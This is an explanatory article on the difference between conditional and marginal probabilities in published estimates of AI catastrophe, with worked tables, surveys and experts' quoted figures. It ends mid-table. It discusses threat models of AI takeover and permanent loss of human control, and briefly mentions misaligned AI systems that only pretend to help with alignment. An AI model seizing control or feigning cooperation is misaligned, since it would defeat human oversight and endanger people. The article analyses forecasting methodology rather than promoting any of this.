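# Conditional and marginal probabilities in estimates of AI catastrophe

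## What is the difference between a conditional and a marginal probability of catastrophe?

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have published many estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as AI systems taking control for good. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom). Some estimates are conditional probabilities, which apply only if a stated condition holds, such as governments passing no new regulation. Others are marginal (or unconditional) probabilities, which average over the ways such conditions may turn out. One person's conditional and marginal estimates can differ several-fold.

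Suppose three people ask a forecaster about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe before 2100. A journalist asks how likely it is if governments leave AI unregulated, and the forecaster answers 30%. A civil servant asks how likely it is under strict international licensing of AI developers, and she answers 5%. An insurer asks only how likely it is, and she answers 15%. These answers are consistent. The journalist and the civil servant each told her what regulation to assume, but the insurer did not, so her third answer also depends on what she expects governments to do.

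### Joint, conditional and marginal

Her numbers are degrees of belief. They measure how confident she is that something will happen, from zero if she is sure it won't to one if she is sure it will. Her 15% cannot be an observed frequency, because there are no past cases of AI ending civilisation to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes degrees of belief from two other concepts that are also called "probability": the support that evidence lends to a claim, and physical chance, such as the chance that a radium atom will decay within a given time.

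Degrees of belief still have to obey some rules. Under Andrey Kolmogorov's standard axioms, no probability is negative, the full set of possibilities has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Apart from the extreme cases of 0 and 1, the axioms don't determine which probabilities to start with. The forecaster can use them to show that a set of estimates is inconsistent, but not that 15% is the right estimate.

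Write C for the catastrophe and B for a background condition. The joint probability, P(C ∩ B), is the probability that both happen. The conditional probability of C given B is the joint probability divided by the probability of the condition:

P(C | B) = P(C ∩ B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than zero.

The conditional probability P(C | B) is the share of a person's belief in futures where B holds that goes to futures where C also happens. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) quotes a 1763 passage in which Thomas Bayes states the same relation the other way round. He says the probability that two successive events both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by that of the second "on the supposition the first happens". The marginal probability P(C) is the probability that C happens, without supposing B.

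To calculate the marginal probability from her conditional ones, the forecaster needs to estimate how likely each background is. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance of no new regulation, a 60% chance of strict licensing, and (a big simplification) no chance of anything else. Her beliefs then fit in a small table.

| | Catastrophe by 2100 | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new regulation | 12% | 28% | 40% |
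| Strict licensing | 3% | 57% | 60% |
| Total | 15% | 85% | 100% |

The four inner cells of the table are joint probabilities. The totals are called "marginal" because they are written in the table's margins. Dividing a cell by its row total gives a conditional probability, so 12/40 gives the journalist's 30% and 3/60 gives the civil servant's 5%.

The general rule is the law of total probability. If the scenarios B₁, B₂ and so on cannot overlap and between them cover every possibility, then

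P(C) = Σᵢ P(C | Bᵢ) P(Bᵢ).

Her two scenarios have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, so the marginal probability of catastrophe is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15, the figure she gave the insurer.

Because the marginal figure is a weighted average, it has to lie somewhere between the lowest and the highest conditional figure. That gives a cheap check on anybody's numbers. Had she told the insurer 40%, then either she had made a mistake or she had a further scenario in mind that is worse than both of these, say a botched regulatory scheme that drives development into secret military projects. (This happens easily. A world of half-hearted regulation has no row in her table at all.)

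Joint and conditional probabilities are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. "There is a 12% chance that governments do nothing and AI then causes a catastrophe" is a joint probability. "If governments do nothing, there is a 30% chance that AI causes a catastrophe" is a conditional one. Both sentences are true of the same forecaster. The direction of the condition also matters. Reading down the first column instead of along the row gives 12/15, or 80%, which is her probability that governments had done nothing, given that a catastrophe happens. She therefore places 80% of the total risk in scenarios where governments do nothing, but she still puts the risk of catastrophe in those scenarios at 30%.

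The marginal probability also omits information. A second forecaster with the same scenario weights might put the risk at 18% without regulation and 13% with it, which again averages to 15%. Both forecasters would give the insurer the same answer, but the first thinks the risk differs between a regulated and an unregulated world by 25 percentage points, and the second thinks it differs by 5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, made this complaint about p(doom) in a thread reproduced in the essay *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. Yudkowsky wrote that people with the same number can have wildly different models behind it, and that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the risk given a particular course of action.

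### What has to accompany the number

A percentage is an estimate only if the forecaster specifies an event, a time horizon and what they are holding fixed. People tend to leave out all three when they exchange p(doom) figures casually.

People who expect the same outcomes can appear to disagree if they define doom differently. A comment under Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who both think that humanity will very probably lose power to AI systems and both doubt that the systems will kill everyone. Alice gives a 90% probability of doom because she counts the loss of power, while Bob gives 5% because he counts only the killing of everyone. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks an AI takeover is unlikely.

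People tend to mix up the time horizon of an estimate with its conditions. King lists several meanings of p(doom), including the probability that AI kills us within 5–10 years, the probability that it does so within 80–200 years, and the probability that we die shortly after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) arrives, given that it arrives. Different arguments are relevant to each. Someone who doubts that today's language models can lead to AGI should give a low probability of catastrophe in the next ten years, but that doubt doesn't directly affect how bad they should expect things to get if AGI does arrive. Such a sceptic and a firm believer in imminent AGI might give the same conditional probability.

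Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to AGI within the decade, and 20% to a catastrophe within the same decade if AGI arrives. If she also thinks that an AI catastrophe cannot happen without AGI, the no-AGI row of the table adds nothing to the sum, and her marginal probability is 0.20 × 0.40, or 8%. Both figures come from the same forecast, but quoting the 20% without its condition makes her probability of catastrophe look two and a half times as high as it is.

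*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends at least separating p(doom) if people build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from p(doom) all things considered. A single number combines the separate questions of how hard the problem is and how competently humanity will handle it. One commenter objects that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the conditional figure could drastically overestimate the actual risk. The commenter doesn't mind asking about situations more dangerous than the expected one, but worries that one person will quote the answer and another will take it as a forecast. That worry seems right, but it is a stronger argument for always stating the condition with the number than for not asking the question.

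The word "unconditional" is also slightly misleading, because even the insurer's 15% depends on everything the forecaster knows at the time, including the state of the technology and legislators' attitudes. In fuller notation, that estimate is P(C | E), where E is her present evidence, and her other answers are P(C | B, E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conditional probability as the probability of something given some evidence or information, and notes that some theorists treat it as the basic notion and build the rest of the theory on it. An estimate is therefore marginal only in the sense that the forecaster has added no supposition to what she already believes.

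So marginal estimates become outdated when circumstances change. If governments agreed on strict licensing tomorrow, and she was certain that it would hold, her answer to the insurer would drop from 15% to 5%, even though her view of the technology hadn't changed. The 5% was already her estimate conditional on strict licensing, and the news would only remove the other row of the table.

The choice of E also explains the difference between two other numbers that people sometimes give, the "inside view" and the ultimate probability, which King mentions as another source of misunderstanding. The inside view is the probability implied by a person's own arguments. The ultimate probability also takes into account that other well-informed people have considered the same question and reached different conclusions. Neither has to be conditional on any assumption about regulation, compute or the behaviour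 of laboratories, so the difference between them does not show how much those things matter.

### Three ways to assume a condition

"Assume there is no new regulation" sounds like a clear instruction, but forecasters can follow it in three ways.

- They can suppose that they learn the condition holds, and report what they would then expect, which is the ordinary conditional probability P(C | B).
- They can suppose that someone brings the condition about, by what Eva and colleagues call an "ideal intervention", which gives the interventional estimate P(C | do(B)) and can yield a different number if something else influences both the condition and the outcome.
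- They can stipulate the condition as a test case, much as an engineer picks a load to try on a bridge, and make no claim at all about how likely it is, as climate scientists do with many of their scenarios.

None of these is the same as learning something. *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition* points out that theorists usually distinguish carefully between supposition and learning, and the forecaster's example shows why they should. She reasons as if licensing were in place while she talks to the civil servant, but her own estimate is still 15% after the call.

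People can usefully ask what would happen if every AI company abandoned its safety work tomorrow, even if they are certain that none will. The ratio formula for P(C | B) is undefined in that case, because P(B) is zero, but they can still work through the stipulated scenario and see which defences fail. They can't include the result in an average without a weight for the scenario, which the stipulation doesn't provide.

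### The other meaning of "marginal"

In AI policy, the word "marginal" mostly appears in the phrase "marginal risk". There it has the economist's sense, as in marginal cost, the cost that one more unit adds, and is unrelated to the margins of a table. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, and absolute risk as the total. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) asks policymakers to focus on whether AI models pose risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. An influential version of the idea is the framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) for judging models that developers publish for anyone to download.

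In symbols, with H for some harm, the marginal risk of releasing a model is

P(H | release) − P(H | no release).

The marginal risk of releasing a model is one conditional estimate minus another. Strictly, both estimates should be interventional, because a release is something a company does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack in the coming year is 4.0% if a company withholds its new model and 4.2% if it releases it. The marginal risk of the release is then 0.2 percentage points. An outsider who thinks the company is equally likely to release or withhold the model would put the marginal probability of an attack at 4.1%. A reader who took "marginal risk" to mean the marginal probability would be wrong by a factor of about twenty.

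The difference is popular because, as Williams and colleagues explain, the absolute risk from a model is hard to quantify. Catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little data, but a comparison can be meaningful even when both levels are uncertain. The comparison needs a baseline, however, which is itself a condition that somebody has to choose. If the chance of attack would have been 1% in a world with only the technology of 2023, the new model's marginal risk is 3.2 points against that world, but only 0.2 points against a world that already contains its rivals' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews AI developers' safety policies and finds that they do not consistently specify which of these two kinds of baseline they use. Williams and colleagues report that by October 2025 at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and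 Google DeepMind, had published safety frameworks that referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models as a point of comparison.

This usage is still current. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing each downloadable model with existing tools and proprietary models to isolate its marginal risk. They consider the added risk minimal if the model only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They also warn that small increases can compound over successive releases, each of which looks acceptable on its own. With the invented figures above, ten releases that each add 0.2 percentage points would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 4% to 6%, even though the marginal risk measured at each release would be only 0.2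 points.

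## What do published estimates of AI catastrophe hold fixed?

Most of the estimates that reach the public come from interviews and social media posts, and few of the people who gave them mentioned a condition. "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" contains no condition, so listeners would naturally take it as a marginal probability, one that allows for whatever governments and companies might do. But the speaker may be assuming something unstated, such as that AGI arrives or that nobody passes a serious law. The probability is then conditional, and listeners can't tell it from a marginal one.

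### The figures quoted in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon did not give a probability in the post. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios printed the reply in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

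Hubinger's estimate is well specified for a published estimate of AI catastrophe. It gives a lower bound on the probability that all humans die within ten years, and it isn't conditional on anything. The same post says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, but this describes the present, so it is part of the evidence for the estimate, not a condition on it.

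In a follow-up post quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low. Hubinger worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The 10% must therefore also cover futures in which no superintelligence arrives within ten years. If Hubinger gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving in that time (an invented figure) and saw no other way for AI to kill everyone, the probability of extinction given superintelligence would be above 20%.

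Journalists sometimes add a condition to an estimate. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", a phrase that does not appear in the post embedded in the article. If the 10% applies only to a world that lacks safeguards, Hubinger's overall estimate must be lower. If 10% is the overall estimate, it already allows for someone finding good safeguards in time, and the estimate for a world that lacks them must be higher.

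Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, sees a 10% to 20% risk that AI will wipe out humanity within the next few decades, as Constantin (2026) notes in *'We're creating alien beings'*. Again there is no condition, and the horizon is loose. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), which also credits Hubinger's figure to Coxon by mistake, Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody knows how to work out a good one. Hinton once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be ten years or less. If the same 10% used to apply to thirty years and now applies to ten, the average yearly risk has tripled, from about 0.35% to about 1.05%, without any change in the number that people quote. (Hinton probably didn't intend anything so exact.)

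Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Hinton's figure "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he meant it to point to a serious risk, not as a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The argument is reasonable, but the bus figure is conditional on boarding, and Hinton's own estimate has no such condition. If Hinton thinks governments may yet keep humanity from boarding, the risk once aboard must be higher than 10% to 20%.

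When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). He gave no time horizon, and the outcome he described is vaguer than the destruction of humanity, since it might include a lasting dictatorship or an attack that most people survive. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay that included a condition but no percentage. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) summarised it as a warning of civilisation-level damage "absent smart, speedy intervention". Readers can't combine the two statements, because they don't know whether the 25% already allows for the intervention.

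The remaining figures are harder to interpret. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios guide for readers alarmed by the Anthropic posts, lists estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, but gives no time horizon or condition for either. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), also from Axios, gives Musk's estimate as "as high as 20%", which sounds more like the top of a range. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a prominent sceptic, declined to give a number and called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

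Yampolskiy's 99.99% makes more sense as a probability conditional on someone building superintelligence. If only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, the marginal probability cannot exceed the probability that someone builds it. A marginal estimate of 99.99% would therefore leave at most a one in ten thousand chance that a treaty, a technical dead end or an unrelated disaster prevents superintelligence from being built. Someone can believe that superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal without being that confident that it will be built.

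### Tournaments and surveys

Forecasting tournaments and surveys at least ask everyone a written question. The best-documented example, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, is now mostly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, and it ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the tournament, 169 people forecast a range of global risks, argued about them in teams and wrote up their reasons. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts in various fields.

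The main question about AI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. For extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The superforecasters' median is therefore more than five times higher for catastrophe than for extinction, even with the conditions unchanged.

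These are marginal estimates, and in their written arguments the forecasters average over different possible futures. Some teams doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Some expected regulation to reduce the risk, and others expected it to fail. The superforecasters gave 4% to a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 0.074% to extinction by nuclear war, so LeCun's comparison, "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", could mean a few per cent or a few hundredths of one per cent, depending on which event he had in mind.

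After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from the 0.225% the same group had given without the assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecasts when they assume advanced AI.

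The fourfold increase is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the later question asked for the probability of human extinction without naming AI as the cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1% in the main tournament, so if they took the later question literally, the assumption of AGI did not change their answer. Most of them probably understood it as a question about AI, since there would be little reason to mention AGI otherwise.

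*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts conducted in autumn 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. For one question, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, and the median share for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5%. For another question, respondents estimated, without that assumption, how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was again 5%. A newspaper that reports "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" could be quoting either the conditional estimate or the marginal one.

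If catastrophe required high-level machine intelligence, and the researchers had any doubt that such intelligence would arrive, their conditional estimate should be higher than their marginal one. The survey can't test this, because the two questions concern different events and people tend to answer in round numbers. Wording also affected the answers in ways that no condition can explain. One version of the marginal question covered only catastrophes that result from humans being unable to control AI, and its median was 10%, twice that of the broader question. No one can consistently give the narrower event a higher probability, but different respondents saw the different versions, so no individual had to be inconsistent. A difference of a few points between two such medians is weak evidence about the effect of a condition.

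A more recent survey asked about a broader event and got higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

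The question sets no condition, whereas the 2026 panels asked experts for a separate figure under each of several scenarios. The question also doesn't mention AI, and one respondent attributed most of their probability to indirect effects of technological advance, such as a nuclear war that follows the collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what counts. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another would not count a future in which considered human preferences still have a major influence, even if no humans of today's kind are left. The 25% is therefore an upper bound on the median respondent's probability of extinction caused by AI, and perhaps a very loose one.

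The organisers acknowledged that most attendees had already decided these risks were worth devoting their careers to, and critics objected that the guest list favoured one cluster of opinion within the field. The attendees' AGI timelines also differed from those of the 2022 forecasters. The median attendee gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2033, and nobody put the 50% date later than 2045. Asking them to assume AGI by 2070 would probably change their estimates very little, because most of them already expect it. The conditions they are uncertain about concern what people will do with AGI.

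### Two authors who separate the numbers

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a one in ten chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century, and one in six for all causes together. An existential catastrophe here means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction. Ord is unusually clear that both figures allow for people responding as the dangers grow. His estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that concern and resources would stay the same, but he thinks they would then have overstated the actual chance of catastrophe.

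Ord compares the total risk to Russian roulette. Humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the revolver, but he expects it to remove one before pulling the trigger. The risk is therefore about one in three conditional on business as usual and one in six on the marginal estimate. There is no matching business-as-usual figure for AI alone. Doubling the AI estimate from one in ten to one in five would mean guessing that the expected response reduces every risk by the same proportion, but governments may well be better at preparing for pandemics than at controlling AI, or the reverse.

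In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the chance that the first AIs past a "point of no return" would want to eliminate humanity. He defines this as the point after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives two estimates, each holding the level of safety effort fixed at a different value. The chance is 50% if companies pursue safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage, and 20% if they make as much effort as they currently do.

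The lower figure depends largely on whether AI that can solve alignment arrives before AI that can take over. Millions of copies of an AI no smarter than the best human researchers might be able to solve alignment, and Alexander thinks such systems may well come first. The argument could fail if alignment is unusually hard for AI to work on, or if misaligned systems only pretend to help.

Both figures are conditional on AI reaching the point of no return, and neither has a date. Nor is 20% Alexander's total for things going wrong. If the first such AIs don't eliminate humanity, Alexander sees an additional 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way, for instance under a regime with abhorrent values. Reading that as 30% of the remaining cases gives

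0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44.

So a reader could quote Alexander at 20%, 44% or 50% from the same few paragraphs. None of these figures averages over how much effort companies might put into safety in future. Alexander gives even odds that, before the point of no return, there will be a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near-disaster as frightening to the public as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such an event would probably change how much companies spend on safety.

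The phrase "business as usual" would mislead anyone comparing Ord's estimates with Alexander's. Ord's business-as-usual figure is the higher of a pair because he compares it with a case where humanity does more, while Alexander's figure for current effort is the lower of a pair because he compares it with a case where the industry does less.

### Conditional claims that sound like forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the condition in the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where "it" is superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding. They consider this claim close to certain, but it has no date, and it is not a forecast that everyone will die. They campaign for an international ban on building superintelligence, which would be pointless if they thought someone was bound to build it.

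People who quote only the second half of the title turn it into a forecast. If someone gives the claim 95% and expects a 40% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by such methods this century, their marginal probability of catastrophe by that route is 38%. If they expect a ban to succeed and put the chance of building it at 5%, their marginal probability is under 5%. They agree with the book equally in both cases. To refute the book's claim, a critic has to argue that people could build superintelligence by present methods and survive.

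Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, made a similar claim with two successive conditions. "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", Christiano expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and if that happens "most people could die". Axios quoted both sentences in full. Semafor, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), quoted only the last four words, without either condition. Semafor also quoted Christiano's judgement that there is "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, which is a marginal statement but doesn't include a number.

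### Society as a backdrop

Some researchers estimate the risk by drawing a tree of the assumptions behind a catastrophe, putting a probability on each branch and multiplying, much as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did in a well-known estimate. A member of a team that built such a tree at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, objected that nearly all of it concerned the AI. The tree had about a dozen nodes for the model's capacities but only two for the outside world, favourable human policy and a continued capacity to develop AI, and it treated both as almost certain. In this critic's view, whether harm becomes permanent depends on whether society can correct it faster than AI makes it worse, so a tree that treats society as passive omits much of the risk.

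The complaint is right about calculations in which a modeller assumes that policy stays as it is and gives that branch a probability of 1. The result looks marginal, but it is conditional on unchanged policy. It could be too high if governments respond better than the modeller assumed, or too low if a race between countries makes them respond worse. The complaint applies less to the 2022 tournament, where forecasters explicitly argued about regulation, and not at all to Ord, who allows for the policy response. It is hardest to assess for the September 2026 figures, because Hinton and Musk may or may not have had governments in mind when they named a percentage.

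The table lists what each estimate covers. "None stated" means that the natural reading is marginal, though the speaker may have assumed something tacitly.

| Estimate | Event | Horizon | Held fixed | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: above 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None stated | Arrival of superintelligence, safety progress, policy |
| Hinton: 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | "Coming decades"; lately perhaps 10 years | None stated | Apparently everything |
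| Amodei: 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None stated | Unclear whether it includes intervention |
| Musk: about 20% | "Doom", undefined | None | None stated | Unclear |
| Yampolskiy: 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | None | None stated; perhaps that superintelligence exists | Unclear |
| LeCun: far below nuclear holocaust | "Doom", undefined | None | None stated | Unclear |
| 2022 tournament: superforecasters 2.13%, experts 12% | AI kills over 10% of humans within 5 years | 2100 | Nothing | Arrival of AGI, regulation, safety work |
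| Tournament follow-up: superforecasters 1%, experts 6% | Human extinction, cause not specified | 2100 | AGI by 2070 | Regulation, safety work |
| AI Impacts survey: median 5% | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | None | High-level machine intelligence exists at some point | Its timing, policy |
| AI Impacts survey: median 5% | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | None | Nothing | Also whether such machines ever exist |
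| Summit attendees: median 25%, mean 34% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | Nothing | Everything |
| Ord: 1 in 10 | AI destroys humanity's long-term potential | 100 years | Nothing | Includes humanity's expected response |
| Ord: about 1 in 3 | The same, from all causes | 100 years | Business as usual | Everything except the response |
| Alexander: 50% | First AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | None | AI reaches that point; safety effort at the level of normal incentives | Technical difficulty |
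| Alexander: 20% | The same | None | AI reaches that point; current safety effort | Technical difficulty |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: near certainty | Everyone dies | None | Someone builds superintelligence by roughly present methods | Who builds it, and when |
| Christiano: "expect", no number | Permanent loss of control | None | Superintelligence without more robust alignment | Who builds it, and when |

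## How far do experts' estimates move when a condition is fixed?

Hubinger, Hinton and Musk each gave a single public estimate, which doesn't show how much their answer would change under a different condition. Comparing different people's estimates doesn't help much, because people disagree about far more than their assumptions. A better method is to ask the same people about the same event several times and change only the condition. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this twice since 2025. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland has done it once, with a much looser definition of catastrophe.

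### Slow and rapid progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answers the institute's questions about AI every month. Its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions, and the organisers report each group's answers separately. The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a question about an AI-related catastrophe. The threshold was the same as in the 2022 tournament, the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, or more than 800 million people at the present population.

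In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts gave separate probabilities under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, gives examples of rapid progress, such as prize-worthy novels, new cancer cures that AI develops independently, and years of research finished in days or weeks. Even the slow scenario includes useful AI, so it is a poor stand-in for a world in which progress stops.

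The table shows the median expert's answers. The row without a scenario also comes from wave 9, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
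| Rapid minus slow | 0.92 points | 4 points | 8 points |

The organisers summarise the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits the estimates for 2050 and 2100, but the estimate for 2030 rises about twelvefold. In percentage points, the increase is smallest for 2030, at less than one point, and largest for 2100, at eight points.

The fivefold difference is between the two extreme scenarios, slow and rapid progress. The panel also has a moderate scenario, to which the average expert in 2025 assigned about half of the probability, but the organisers' summary of wave 9 includes no catastrophe figures for it. The risk estimate that assumes rapid progress is 3.3 times the unconditional estimate for 2030, 2.5 times for 2050 and twice for 2100. A journalist who quoted the rapid-progress figure as the experts' overall forecast would therefore overstate that forecast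 two- or threefold, while quoting the slow-progress figure would understate it by a factor of two to four.

The scenarios fix the state of AI in 2030 and nothing after that. A slow 2020s could still lead into a very fast 2030s, and in the previous wave the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. One might therefore expect the two scenarios to converge over the century. The ratio does drop after 2030, but then it stays at five all the way to 2100. Perhaps the experts think a fast start does lasting damage. Their written reasons point that way, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. (Or perhaps people who have just written 1% and 5% find 2% and 10% natural numbers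 to write next.)

The experts disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first, but neither scenario specifies regulation. In the same survey wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The 10% estimate for rapid progress is therefore conditional on the pace of AI but still averages over possible government responses.

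The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Under rapid progress, their median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 15%, and the 10% for AI is two-thirds of that. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Some experts could hardly imagine a catastrophe without AI because they thought it was becoming involved in every route to disaster. Others thought the dangers unrelated to AI were substantial.

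With no scenario, the median estimates of risk by 2100 were 10% from any cause and 5% from AI. Under rapid progress, the total rose by half, to 15%, and the AI risk doubled, to 10%. Subtracting the AI median from the total leaves about five points in both cases, so the condition seems to raise only the risk from AI. The subtraction is only approximate, because a different person can be in the middle for each question.

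Estimates for other outcomes moved less. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, about 1.5 times as much. The forecasts for 2026 already differed, at $25 billion and $31 billion, even though the scenarios describe AI in 2030. The experts presumably treated rapid progress partly as a sign of what is already under way, so a gap between scenarios is not necessarily an effect of the condition.

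The answers to one question don't show how far the experts' estimate moved. The experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, under rapid progress, at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two today. Without a scenario, they expected the number to stay at about two. Someone who expects two may still think four is quite possible, so the second answer doesn't give a probability to compare with the 25%.

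The organisers' summary has no superforecaster figures for the catastrophe question, which is unfortunate because superforecasters and experts differed so much in 2022. The two groups were close on several other questions in 2026. Both gave a 50% chance that a government would restrict a release by 2030, and an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This doesn't show that they have also converged on catastrophe, since people can agree about the technology and still disagree about what it would do.

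### Existing practice and pragmatic mitigations

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) varied how much people do about the risks instead of how fast AI improves. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The researchers divided AI risk into 24 categories, from discrimination to weapons. The experts rated only those they knew about, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters.

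For each category, an expert distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might follow within five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this under two scenarios:

- In "business as usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations".
- In "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

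Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable intangible damage, such as a global collapse of democracy. The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm for five of the 24 categories.

| Category | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 1.8 |
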